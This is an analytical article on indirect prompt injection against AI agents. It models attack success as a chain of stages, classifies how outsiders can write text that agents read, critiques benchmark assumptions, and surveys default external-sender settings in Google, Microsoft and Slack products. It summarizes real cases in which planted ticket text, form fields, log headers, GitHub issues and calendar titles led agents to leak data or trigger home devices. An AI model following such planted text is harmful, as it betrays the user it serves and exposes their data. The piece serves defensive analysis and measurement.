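# What an outsider must do to place text where an AI agent will read it, and what prompt injection benchmarks assume

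## How text written by outsiders reaches an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as mail, search or payment functions, and reading what they return. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) also requires that the system keep state over many turns and plan toward a goal. Prompt injection is an attack in which a third party plants instructions in an email, web page, calendar entry, support ticket or other material that the agent reads while working for someone else. Researchers often call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from a user typing hostile text directly into the chat, though OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" alone for the third-party case.

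In this scenario, the attacker must place text where the agent will later read it, without interacting with the agent directly. Locations differ greatly in how easily an outsider can write to them.

### From a tool call to the context window

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it take actions, a developer gives it a list of tools and writes code that runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop for its Claude models. The application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The application's code runs the operation, then sends the model the original conversation, the model's reply and the result. This repeats until the model's reply contains no tool request.

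The text a tool returns is called the tool output, and the text the model processes to produce its next reply is called the context window. The loop adds the tool output to the context window. If an employee asks an agent to summarize the day's open support tickets, the model requests the ticket-listing tool, the code fetches forty tickets, and text written by forty strangers is then in the same context window as the employee's request. Anthropic's format even puts the tool output in a user-type message, though in its own labelled block. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's servers run the loop, so a page can enter the context window before the developer's code receives any of it.

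### Why a model may treat data as an instruction

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which attackers type commands into web forms. Programmers can stop the older attack by passing the form's contents to the database as a parameter, which the database engine can never interpret as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from the text they apply to. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so.

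Developers can train models to give less weight to instructions that appear in data, and can mark the data as data. Both make a model less likely to obey planted text. David C thinks neither creates a boundary between instructions and data like the one databases have, and that the problem may never have a complete fix.

The same words can be an attack in one context and a legitimate instruction in another. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The sender matters too, since a request for confidential figures may be routine from a colleague and an attack from a stranger. A filter that checks only the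 text, without the user's request or the sender's standing, will sometimes be unable to distinguish an attack from a legitimate instruction.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first full statement of the problem in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). The term "prompt injection" dated from the year before, but until then most people had pictured a user attacking the chatbot they were talking to. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves outside material, anyone who can write that material can try to steer the model. They built small test applications on GPT-4 with tools for search, mail, an address book and memory, and showed that planted text could be used to steal data, spread by email and persist in memory between sessions.

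Those applications delivered content that the researchers had prepared. For the tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat that used the browser sidebar, they put the text in a page on their own machine, partly to avoid leaving live attacks on the public web. The demonstrations therefore began at the point where the model reads the text. Results were weaker in the one case where the model might not have read it. Planted comments aimed at the code assistant GitHub Copilot worked much less well inside larger programs, where the tool's undisclosed rules determined which snippets the model would see.

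### One support ticket, five stages

For example, a company might have a public support form on its website and staff who use an agent that can read tickets, look up customer records and send email. An outsider, meaning someone with no job, login or special access at the company or its suppliers, could fill in the form.

An outsider must first get the text into a field the agent reads. This is easy on an open form, where the description box accepts whatever a visitor types, but other fields let an outsider control only a few characters or none.

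The text must then survive, meaning that the instruction is still intact in the store that the agent's tool reads from. A spam filter may discard the ticket, the form may cut it off at a fixed length, the ticketing software may strip out formatting, or an employee may close it as junk.

Next, the agent has to read the planted text. Exposure is the moment that text enters the agent's context window. An attacker who plants content "cannot control whether or when an agent reads it" (*Beyond Instruction Override*, 2026). For example, an employee may never ask the agent about the ticket that contains the text, or the tool may return only subject lines.

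If the agent reads the ticket, it may summarize it like any other, flag it, or refuse. The attack goes forward only if the model follows the planted text. In practice, this means issuing the tool calls the attacker wanted, such as looking up a customer's record and emailing it to a given address.

Even then, the mail may not go out, because the company may block messages to unknown addresses or require a person to approve them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar control in ChatGPT. When the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, the system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

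Researchers have taken this route against real products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* reports that the security firm Cato Networks demonstrated in June 2025 that a support ticket submitted through Atlassian's Jira Service Management could carry planted text to an AI assistant. A few months later, in an attack called ForcedLeak, researchers at Noma Security used the description field of a public sales-enquiry form to make Salesforce's Agentforce agent leak customer data, The Hacker News (2025) reported. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce blocked the last step of the attack by restricting the agent to trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that an attacker could have exploited.

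OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records a further case in which outsiders could get into both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio through public forms. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported another set of Agentforce weaknesses that September. These findings all come from security researchers, and they show that the route exists but provide little evidence of how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

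### The chain as a product

Each stage can only happen if the one before it did, so the probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(placed) × P(survives, given placed) × P(read, given survives) × P(followed, given read) × P(takes effect, given followed)

Here "harm" means that the action the attacker wanted takes effect, and the probability is for one attempt by one outsider. The formula is the product rule for nested events, so it does not assume that the stages are independent, but each factor must be measured on text that passed the earlier stages. If a filter removes the most blatant tickets, P(followed, given read) has to be measured on the tickets that got past the filter. A test that feeds the model unfiltered text may produce a different estimate.

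Others have multiplied stages in this way. *SynChain* (2026) uses the chance that an agent fetches the planted material, that the text outlasts the summarizing of memory, and that the model then acts on it, to explain why attacks which must pass through several subtasks collapse after about three. (*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) also has stages, but it uses them to record how far known attacks got, up to five steps, rather than how likely each step was.)

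OpenAI says that a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported to the company, worked 50% of the time in testing. The test used one request, in which the user told the assistant to research that day's emails and read every source on their company's new-employee process. Few requests could make the assistant more likely to open the planted message, so the 50% figure alone doesn't show how often the attack would work in ordinary use.

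Here are two imaginary companies that run the same model, against the same planted text, with the same 50% chance that the model follows what it reads. **All the numbers are invented.**

| Stage | Company A: agent reads every ticket and sends mail freely | Company B: agent opens tickets on request and staff approve mail |
|---|---|---|
| Placed | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Survives, given placed | 0.90 | 0.40 |
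| Read, given survives | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Followed, given read | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Takes effect, given followed | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Harm, per attempt | about 32% | 0.1% |

The risk differs by a factor of more than 300, and a test of the model alone would give both companies the same score.

LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which entrants wrote emails to attack an email assistant, provides real counts for part of such a chain. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) sorted its roughly 460,000 submissions by how far each one got. The assistant retrieved about 98% of them. A defense then caught 49.66% of all submissions, another 46.80% passed the defense but triggered no tool call, and 0.72% succeeded completely. These figures imply that about half of the retrieved emails passed the defense, that only about 3.5% of those led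 to a tool call, the lowest success rate of these steps, and that about 42% of those calls had both the right destination and the right content.

Entrants could submit whatever they liked, so placing text took no effort. A contest also attracts many idle attempts, which lower the average success rate below what a determined attacker would achieve. Dividing the headline shares does not give the conditional probabilities. In the contest's first phase, 11.11% of submissions led to a tool call, far more than the sequence above allows, which suggests that many of those calls came in runs where the defense had already raised an alarm.

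### What an attack success rate measures

The usual score in this field is the attack success rate. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark that plants text where the agent will come across it during its task, defines this rate as the fraction of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

In most benchmarks that number covers only the end of the chain, because the test's designers place the text themselves, nothing filters it, and the task sends the agent to it. P(placed), P(survives) and P(read) therefore all equal one. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that most evaluations assume the malicious text is already in the model's context, although text that nobody has tuned for retrieval rarely gets there. Recent threat models support this criticism. *AgentSecBench* (2026) grants the attacker influence over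 retrieved content and tool outputs, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) grants write access to material that the agent fetches in normal work. *Bad Memory* (2026) starts with the text already in the agent's memory files and treats how it got there as out of scope. For some tests in *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw agent, the researchers loaded the poisoned content beforehand, so the first phase succeeded every time "by construction".

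This is acceptable experimental practice, since testing how a model behaves after reading planted text requires making sure that it reads some. Such a test estimates P(followed) × P(takes effect), so it would be a mistake to treat the result as P(harm). The second factor reflects the rules of a simulated mailbox or bank rather than those of any real company.

An attack success rate can be misleading when the planted text never reaches the agent. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a reported success rate of 62.8% for attacks on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. With the test software corrected, the agent reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none. The old figure came largely from undelivered text combined with a scoring flaw. Undelivered text can also lower the success rate, which makes the model appear more resistant. In *Depth-Dependent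 Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), each further turn before the planted text was due to appear cut the odds of success roughly threefold, mainly because more tasks ended before the agent got that far.

The remedy is to record whether the planted text reached the model separately from whether the model followed it. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) does this over 14,560 runs. By one of its two scoring methods, 5.6% of runs ended in full success and 68.4% in an explicit refusal, while in 21.6% the planted text reached the model but didn't have the effect the attacker wanted. The two methods give nearly the same rate of full success but put partial compliance at 2.0% and 7.3%, so whether a run counts as following the planted text depends somewhat on the scoring method.

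### Prerequisites and friction

An attacker can face two kinds of obstacle early in the chain, prerequisites and friction, and trying again can help only against friction. A prerequisite is a condition that must be met before the text can be placed at all. For example, only members of a company's private chat workspace can post in its channels, so for a stranger P(placed) is zero and the whole product is zero, however likely the model is to follow the text's instructions. Friction makes placement harder or less likely without ruling it out, as when a spam filter on a public support form discards most of what an attacker sends.

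If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Company B, where p is 0.1%, a hundred tickets give the attacker about a 10% chance, and a thousand give about 63%. Real attempts are seldom independent. A filter that rejects a message once will probably reject near-copies of it, and the support team should notice a thousand strange tickets. Still, repeated attempts can improve the attacker's chances only if p is above zero. To get into the private workspace, the attacker must first become a member, perhaps by persuading an employee to send an invitation, and P(placed) should include the chance of doing so.

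## What counts as write access to a data field

An outsider has write access to a field if they can control some or all of the characters it holds when the agent's tool reads it. For example, a stranger can control part of the text in a company's support queue, bank statement and server logs, even though they cannot post in its private workspace.

The definition applies to fields because the contents of one record usually come from several sources. In a support ticket, the visitor writes the description, the ticketing software assigns the number, and an employee sets the priority. An agent that retrieves only the number and priority of each open ticket doesn't read anything the visitor wrote.

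An outsider can also cause characters to appear in a field without deciding what they are. Anyone who opens a ticket causes the software to record the time, but the software sets the digits. A tester can check for write access by submitting a harmless random string, made of characters the field allows, and looking for it in the tool output. Even a number field can pass this check. Someone who pays a company $41.73 decides those characters, although no instruction would fit in them. A record of write access should therefore note roughly how much the outsider can write.

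The definition covers placement alone. Whether the text survives and whether the agent reads it are separate questions.

### Control of a tool, a page or a ranking

An attacker who runs a tool can put any text in any field the tool returns, so it makes little sense to ask which of those fields an outsider could write to. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, has one entry for planting data in a source that a legitimate tool later retrieves, and another for a tool that deliberately returns manipulative content. The attacker may not need text at all. MITRE's example is an email tool that sends the requested message but secretly blind-copies the attacker. This attack isn't prompt injection, because the model follows no planted instruction.

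Control of a whole web page also goes beyond write access to part of it. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tools that detect prompt injection on web pages, separates a site's owner from a malicious user. The owner can change anything on the page, including the color of individual pixels, while the user can post only what the site allows, such as a comment, a product listing or an image. For simplicity, the paper counts an attacker who has broken into a site as its owner. Such an attacker can change the page as the owner can, but breaking into a well-known shop is far harder than registering a new domain.

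Some attacks don't fit on one side of this split. The benchmark has 991 malicious text samples from five attacks, and one of these attacks, VPI, uses pop-ups as well as emails and messages. The summary table of attacks assigns VPI to a malicious user, while the description of the attack assigns it to the website owner. VPI has 145 samples, so the share of all samples that require the attacker to own the website is 47% if we follow the table and 61% if we follow the description. Sorting VPI's samples by type gives about 58%, because 31 are emails or messages that an ordinary sender could write and the other 114 appear to be pop-ups.

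A page can also have more than two kinds of author. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defense for web-browsing agents, sorts page content into four origins: the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external parties such as advertisers. In its sample of more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from over 1,500 popular sites, only 1.2% lay on the chain of nested page elements that leads to a button, link or form field. On most sites, then, reviewers and advertisers write in separate areas and have little influence over the text that labels or encloses the site's controls.

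Votes, downloads and stars can make an item more prominent without letting the attacker add text to it. MITRE has an entry for attackers who build up downloads and GitHub stars so that people will adopt a malicious component. A higher ranking can raise P(read), since an agent is more likely to open the top result, but somebody still has to write the text. A fake review adds text to a field and also helps to push a product up the list. Villa and colleagues leave it to the platform's moderators to deal with reviews that only persuade an agent to prefer one product, since the agent is still doing the task the user gave it.

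### Six classes of write access

Fields differ in what an outsider needs before writing to them, and the six classes below follow that condition.

| Class | What an outsider needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open submission | A public form, or an account that anyone can create | Issue on a public code repository |
| Delivery to an address | An address that accepts messages from strangers | Email to an employee |
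| Membership required | An invitation or approval from someone inside | Message in a private workspace |
| Transaction or relationship required | A purchase, payment, booking or other dealing with the victim | Delivery note on an order |
| Owner only | The owner's own access | Text of a company's policy page |
| Machine-generated text with outsider-supplied characters | An action that makes software record what the outsider sent | Browser name in a web server's log |

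*The Devil is in the Context*, by Chang and colleagues, examines six attacks on real products, one of which required only open submission. The attacker put text in an issue on a public GitHub repository and made it look like a normal problem report. When the user asked an agent to deal with the issue, the agent fetched information from private repositories and published it in the public one.

Filing a GitHub issue requires an account, but anyone can create one, so the field still counts as open submission. A field counts as membership if a person or company has to approve the account.

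The same kind of field can fall into different classes on different sites. A product review is open submission if anyone can post one, but requires a transaction if the shop accepts reviews only from buyers. Testers should therefore classify a field by how the particular product configures it and by the easiest route open to an outsider. If anyone can fill in a ticket's description through a public web form, the field is open submission, even if customers can also fill it in from their private accounts.

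"Owner only" refers to fields owned by somebody other than the attacker. An attacker can also own a website and write anything on it, but since anyone can put up a web page, it makes more sense to treat such a page as open submission to the web. The attacker can then place the text trivially, but still has to get the agent to visit the page, which is the hard part.

The table is not ordered by difficulty. A company may heavily filter email from strangers but leave the text that arrives with a one-cent payment unfiltered.

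### Adding text and replacing it

Most outsiders who can write to a record can only add to it. They can send another email to an inbox or post another comment under an article, but they can't edit the messages already there. *On Task, Off Track*, published in October 2026, makes this limit part of its benchmark. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, write the agent's input as a pair:

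x = (t, u)

Here t holds the user's request and the developer's instructions, and u holds the untrusted material that the agent needs for the task. An attack changes the input to

x′ = (t, u′), with u′ in C(u)

where C(u) is the set of all versions of u that someone could produce by inserting text at a designated place and leaving everything else intact. The attacker can't edit, delete, replace or reorder the original content, and can't touch t.

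Whether an attacker can replace text or only add it affects what a test measures. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on planning notes that give a start time of 10 a.m. An attacker who could replace text would change the time in the notes to 11 a.m. The assistant would then announce the wrong time by reporting the notes accurately, without following any instruction from the attacker. An attacker who can only add text has to leave the correct time in the notes and get the assistant to follow the planted text instead. A benchmark that allows replacement can therefore fail to distinguish a model that trusted false data from one that followed a planted instruction.

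An attacker who can only add text can still do harm. Gong and colleagues tested seven models with attacks that asked for an almost correct answer containing one error, and compared them with attacks that had a fixed, unrelated goal. With three attempts allowed per sample, the attacks that asked for an error succeeded more often on every model. Even against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, their success rate on language tasks such as summarizing was 36.7%, compared with 3.2% for the fixed-goal attacks.

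These rates still depend on the attacker having more access and information than a typical outsider would. The rule restricts how the attacker can change the material, but the benchmark gives the attacker access to the designated place regardless of who could write there in practice. The model that generated the attacks was also given the user's request, the relevant surrounding content, a correct answer and, for agent tasks, the tool descriptions. A stranger filling in a support form would have to guess most of that.

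*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same month for command-line agents, describes the position of planted text in more detail. Its software can append text to the end of a file or other surface, prepend it at the start, insert it inline, or replace what is there. Of the 56 released attack templates, 50 append, five prepend and one replaces. None inserts text inline, an option the software supports for future templates. *INFUSE* therefore mostly tests added text, although these counts are of templates, and the number of tasks varies by template.

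Readers can't tell who could have added a piece of text just from whether it was appended, prepended or substituted for existing text. Any user can append to a public comment thread, but appending a line to the README file of someone else's code project usually requires a maintainer to accept the change. Prepending may also need no special permission, since a new email goes to the top of an inbox that shows the latest message first. Replacing text is more likely to require being an owner or an editor, but public wikis let strangers do it too.

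The inline position deserves more attention than it gets in the released templates. In this position, the outsider's text sits inside a sentence written by software, such as a notification that includes the sender's display name. This is typical of the machine-generated class.

### Testing the definition on hard cases

When a browser requests a page, it sends a User-Agent header, a line of text that identifies the browser, and many web servers copy that line into their logs. The company's server writes the log, but the visitor chooses what the header contains. An outsider therefore has write access to that part of the log entry for their request, but not to any other entry.

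Researchers at the security firm Tenable used this route against Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for managing cloud systems. They sent a request with planted text in the header, and the assistant processed the text when a user asked for help with the logs. The user would have had to open another panel to see the whole entry. SecurityWeek reported that Google has since patched the weakness. A defender who checked only who can log in to the logging system would have missed this route.

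Someone who sends money can usually attach a payment reference, a message that appears in the recipient's transaction record. Making the payment therefore gives the sender write access to part of that record. The sender chooses the message and the amount, but the bank supplies the date and account details. The message must often be very short, which limits what an attacker could do with it.

Nguyen and colleagues list **file names** among the five kinds of target in *INFUSE*, along with file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Whether an outsider can write to a file name depends on how the file arrived. The sender of an email attachment chooses its name, so the name comes under delivery to an address. Employees name the files they create on their own computers, and a stranger can't write to those names. Some services give every upload a new random name. If the agent's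 tool returns only the new name, the outsider loses write access to that field, even though the file's contents are unchanged.

In its threat model, *INFUSE* lists an error message from a third-party service among the things an attacker might control, along with a README in a public repository and a comment in a Stack Overflow snippet. An attacker can control an error message in two ways, which require very different access. A service may repeat part of an outsider's input, for example by reporting that no customer exists under the name the outsider typed. This gives the outsider write access to part of a machine-generated message. To write the whole message, the attacker must control the service, and an attacker with that kind of access to one of the victim's suppliers is no longer an outsider.

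The same care applies to most text that appears while an agent works. *INFUSE* tracks 12 kinds of surface that an agent reads from. Seven of them, including logs, error messages and terminal output, hold text that software produces during the run, and you can't tell from the name of the surface who supplied the contents of that text.

**A tool description from a malicious server.** The operator of a tool server writes the description the model uses to learn what each tool does and how to call it, and a malicious operator can plant instructions there. MITRE notes that the model may not need to call the tool, since the descriptions of all connected tools can enter the context window together. This is control of a tool, which falls outside write access as defined here. It is a separate threat from a stranger writing in a field of a legitimate tool, because someone at the victim's organization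 must first connect the malicious server.

In one attack in *WAInjectBench*, a malicious user uploads a product image with small pixel changes that lead a captioning model to write text that misdirects the agent. If the user can steer the caption reliably, they are deciding its characters, so the caption belongs in the machine-generated class. But this gives the user less control than typing would. Human annotators found explicit instructions in only 94 of the 298 captions from this attack, though some of the attacks could work without them.

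### How existing schemes record access

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to score the severity of software flaws, includes a metric for the privileges an attacker needs. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University center that coordinates the handling of software flaws, describes the metric's three values in *Privileges Required*. "None" means the attacker needs no prior authorization, "Low" means basic access, such as an ordinary user's, and "High" means significant control, such as an administrator's. An account that people can create for themselves generally doesn't count as a privilege, which matches the treatment of GitHub accounts above.

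The metric would group the six classes coarsely. A public form, an email address, a payment and a log entry would normally all score "None", although paying someone takes more than filling in a form. The metric also doesn't cover how an attacker obtains credentials. For the private workspace, CVSS would record that the attacker needs a member's access, but not how likely a stranger is to get an invitation, which is the main thing P(placed) has to estimate.

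CVSS covers reading in a separate metric. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* distinguishes attacks that need no action from another person ("None"), limited and involuntary interaction ("Passive"), or specific, conscious steps from the user ("Active"). An attack on an agent that automatically processes every new ticket would score "None". The log attack on Gemini would probably score "Passive", since the user only had to ask an ordinary question about the logs. The metric captures some of what determines exposure, but it doesn't measure how often users ask such a question.

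Attack Complexity comes closest to friction, but its meaning has changed. An early definition, reproduced in CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity*, covered special access conditions and gave the example of a flaw that works only if the user opens an email. The current definition covers the effort needed to get around built-in defenses, so a strict spam filter might justify a "High" rating. CVSS version 4.0 also has an Attack Requirements metric, which Rapid7 (2023) describes as recording whether an attack depends on particular conditions. That metric might cover whether the agent has access to the log at all. An old and a new complexity score can therefore both be "High" for different reasons.

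The taxonomy that Chang and colleagues published in November 2026, with several authors from Microsoft's Security Response Center, is specific to prompt injection. It describes each attack along nine dimensions with two values each, which gives 512 combinations:

- whether the system trusts the source
- whether the attack is in one piece or several
- whether the user can see the planted text
- whether a human reader could understand it without decoding or translation
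- whether it takes effect only under a stated condition
- whether it aims to change the agent's memory or other lasting state
- whether it relates to the topic of the user's task
- whether it aims to change which actions the agent takes, or only their content
- whether it leaves the user's task intact

None of the nine records who could have written the text. The nearest is the source label, which records the trust that the system's own policy gives a source. Chang and colleagues illustrate it with two emails containing the same instruction. The one from outside the organization comes from an untrusted source, and the one from a colleague comes from a trusted source, because that is how the policy treats the two senders. (They had to mark the label as unknown for AgentDojo, which doesn't state the trust status of its planted text.)

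In five of the six real cases, the single label "untrusted" covers sources as different as the public GitHub issue, a spreadsheet cell and a PDF on the user's own computer. Anyone can file a public issue, but a stranger would first have to get the spreadsheet or PDF to the user. The sixth case used a modified copy of a "skill", a package of instructions that a user installs for an agent. It is labeled "trusted" because the user had accepted the skill, but the label doesn't specify how an attacker would get the altered copy installed.

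For example, suppose that a company's policy distrusts public tickets and outside email but trusts everything from its own systems and its bank. **The entries below are judgments about this imaginary company.**

| Field | Class | Privileges Required | Source label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in a public ticket | Open submission | None | Untrusted |
| Email from a stranger | Delivery to an address | None | Untrusted |
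| Message in the private workspace | Membership required | Low | Trusted |
| Payment reference on a bank statement | Transaction required | None | Trusted |
| Company policy page | Owner only | High | Trusted |
| Browser name in a server log | Machine-generated | None | Trusted |

The payment reference and browser name rows are a concern because outsiders can write to both fields, yet a defense that restricts only untrusted sources would let them through. Chang and colleagues note more generally that an attacker who can poison a trusted resource may avoid restrictions on untrusted content. To find such fields, a defender needs to record write access separately from trust. The opposite mismatch also occurs when a policy classifies all web pages as untrusted, including a government site that no outsider can edit.

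MITRE added an entry called *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* (AML.T0093) to *ATLAS* in October 2025. It rates the technique's maturity as "Demonstrated", below the "Realized" rating it gives tool poisoning. According to the entry, any public-facing application that accepts text could be a target, including email, shared document systems such as OneDrive and Google Drive, and ticketing systems such as Jira. The entry also covers text inside images, screenshots and invoices that software later reads.

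This entry is the closest existing match to write access by an outsider, because it concerns how the text gets in. But it covers several classes. A stranger can email an employee without permission, while a document in a company's shared drive may be open to everyone with the link or only to people an employee has added.

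## Sharing permissions and rules for external senders

Anyone who knows an employee's email address can try to send them a message, a meeting invitation or a shared file. The platform's rules for external senders control whether the text then appears in the employee's account, so they largely determine P(placed). These rules can differ between customers of the same product.

The default setting matters because many people probably never change it. A user can close a route into one account, while an administrator can close it for a whole company. Some platforms also require the recipient to approve a sender or an item before a conversation starts or an event appears.

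An acceptance step protects a person better than it protects an agent. Someone who ignores a strange invitation may never read the text in it. An agent reads through a tool, which may return messages the user hasn't opened or requests the user hasn't answered. For example, Ask Gemini in Google Chat, launched on August 26, can search a user's Gmail, Drive and Calendar (Google, 2026). A search could find an unopened email from a stranger because it is in the same mailbox as the user's other mail.

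### Default rules on six surfaces

The table gives the rule for a sender who has had no earlier contact with the recipient. Each date shows when the rule was in force.

| Surface | Default for strangers | Who can tighten it | Visible before acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email in Gmail (April 2026) | Arrives in the mailbox, subject to filtering | User or mail administrator | Yes, there is no acceptance step |
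| Google Calendar invitation (August 2026) | Calendar adds the event, though some accounts may hold it back | User; administrator for a company | Yes, if Calendar adds the event; otherwise by email |
| Google Drive file (July–August 2026) | Appears under "Shared with me" unless the company blocks it | Administrator; users can remove a file afterwards | Yes, there is no acceptance step |
| Google Chat invitation (December 2025) | Anyone can send one | User | Not specified |
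| Microsoft Teams chat (April 2026) | Open to outside organizations, except those with only trial subscriptions | Administrator; users can block a sender | Not specified |
| Slack Connect direct message (June 2026) | Any organization on Pro and Business+; only verified ones on Enterprise | Workspace or organization administrators | A note with the invitation, yes (December 2025); the conversation, no |

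Email is the most open of the six. If Google Calendar holds back a stranger's invitation, the user still gets it by email, according to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*.

People can also share files through Google Drive without the recipient's approval. Workalizer's *Navigating Unwanted Shares* cites a community expert's explanation that anyone who guesses a person's email address can share a file with them. However, Google said in October 2024 that it checks files from outside a work or school account for phishing and malware.

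Companies can be stricter. In July 2026, Google let administrators turn external sharing on, turn it off, or limit it to a list of trusted domains. Turning it off stops employees from sharing files with outsiders, but administrators must select another option to block files that outsiders send in. A company that worries mainly about leaks might overlook that option, and strangers' files could still arrive.

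By default, Drive puts an "External" label on files that outsiders own. The label doesn't appear if one of the company's own Google Groups can access the file, even if the group has outside members. The label is a visual warning for people, so a tester would have to check whether the agent's tool passes it on to the agent.

A file that a user has removed from "Shared with me" may still show up in Drive search results, according to Google's *Find files shared with you in Drive* (as of August 2026). An agent that searches Drive could therefore still find an unwanted file that an employee believes is gone.

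In Google Chat, a user who doesn't want invitations from strangers has to opt out. On December 17, 2025, Google introduced a setting that limits outside contact to people who are in the user's contacts or have dealt with the user before (Google, 2025). Users can apply it to one-to-one conversations, group spaces or both.

Teams is similarly open by default, but with more conditions. External access, which lets people in different organizations chat, is initially on for all organizations and users. Both organizations have to permit the contact, so a stranger needs an account in an organization that also allows external chat. Signing up for a free trial isn't enough, because Teams blocks trial-only organizations. A stranger can also use a free personal account if the recipient's administrator lets people with those accounts start conversations.

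An administrator can also allow contact only from listed domains, or block listed domains and allow all others. People from blocked domains can still join meetings anonymously if the company allows anonymous participants. Users can accept or block a chat from outside the company. Microsoft's administrator page doesn't specify whether users can read the first message before they choose, or whether an agent could retrieve it. A tester can use the random-string check to find out.

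By default, Slack lets members on the Pro and Business+ plans accept direct-message invitations from any organization, while members on Enterprise plans can accept them only from organizations that Slack has verified. Administrators can reverse either default. People who already share a channel can message each other without an invitation.

The recipient has to accept an invitation before a Slack conversation starts, but the invitation may include a message from the sender. Slack removed the option to customize invitations in March 2021, on the day it launched these direct messages, after users warned that people could send abuse that way, Fortune (2021) reported. But Slack's instructions from December 2025 say that mobile users can read any message the sender included before they accept. Slack also sends invitations by email, so an agent that reads the inbox might encounter one without having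 access to Slack.

### Who controls Google Calendar's invitation setting

Google Calendar has three settings for incoming invitations:

- "From everyone" adds every invitation sent directly to the user's address.
- "Only if the sender is known" adds events from people in the user's organization or contacts, or people the user has interacted with before.
- "When I respond to the invitation in email" adds an event only after the user replies.

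Under the first setting, a stranger can write an event title that appears in the user's calendar without the user doing anything. Google (2021) noted that users who chose instead to add events only after replying would get an email for every invitation, even if the organizer had decided not to send one. Under the first setting, then, an event could arrive without an email for the company's mail filter to inspect.

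Administrators had no control over this setting in December 2021, and the stricter option was off by default. In July 2022, Google added the known-senders option and let administrators choose the default for their users (*Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar*, 2022). As of June 2026, administrators still couldn't enforce that default, because users could override it, according to Google's *Automatically add events to calendars*.

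That changed on August 14, 2026, when Google began letting administrators decide which of the three options users can select. Previously, administrators could choose only the default, according to Suitebriar's *Google Workspace Updates Weekly Recap August 10th*. The default after the change is "From everyone", according to thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, so the open option remains available unless a company removes it.

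The default for personal accounts is less certain. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, as it stood in August 2026, describes holding back invitations from unknown senders as the default. Zeeg's *Google Calendar "Unknown senders" email invitations* describes the known-senders setting as on by default for "some users". Both companies sell scheduling software, so they probably hear mainly from people whose invitations failed to appear. Google may have given different accounts different defaults, so a tester should check the setting in the account being tested.

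Other people can see some invitations before they appear on the owner's calendar. The owner of a shared calendar can let people with permission to view or edit its events see all invitations, including those from unknown senders. An executive's assistant might have this permission, and an agent working through the assistant's account could perhaps read a stranger's event that the executive has never seen.

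In August 2026, Google also added a way to block individual senders. Blocking someone removes the current event and prevents new invitations from that person. This helps against a persistent sender, but the user has to notice the event first, and by then an agent may have read it.

### Calendar invitations that reached Gemini

The best-documented attack by this route is in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), which tested the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant, all powered by Google's Gemini models. The threat model assumes that the attacker knows the victim's email address and can send them an email or invitation, or share a file with them. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, expertise in attacking machine-learning systems or special hardware.

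Most of the demonstrations put the planted text in the title of a calendar event. The user then had to ask the assistant about upcoming events, for example "what are my next events?" The assistant fetched the events, and the planted title entered the context window along with the genuine ones. In many demonstrations, the harmful action came later, when the user thanked the assistant.

Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack. It requires some action from the victim, but they argue that an average user checks meetings or email several times a day anyway. That seems right about checking a calendar, but P(read) depends on how often people ask an assistant to check it for them, which the study doesn't measure.

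Outside the calendar, the assistants turned on a boiler, opened windows, started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, and sent meeting titles to an external server. One invitation caused the assistant to delete another event. The attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android.

Of the 14 attack scenarios in the study, the one that plants disinformation in Gemini's long-term memory relies on another researcher's earlier demonstration. For the scenario in which an attack spreads from victim to victim, Nassi and colleagues demonstrated a data theft and described what an attacker could build from it.

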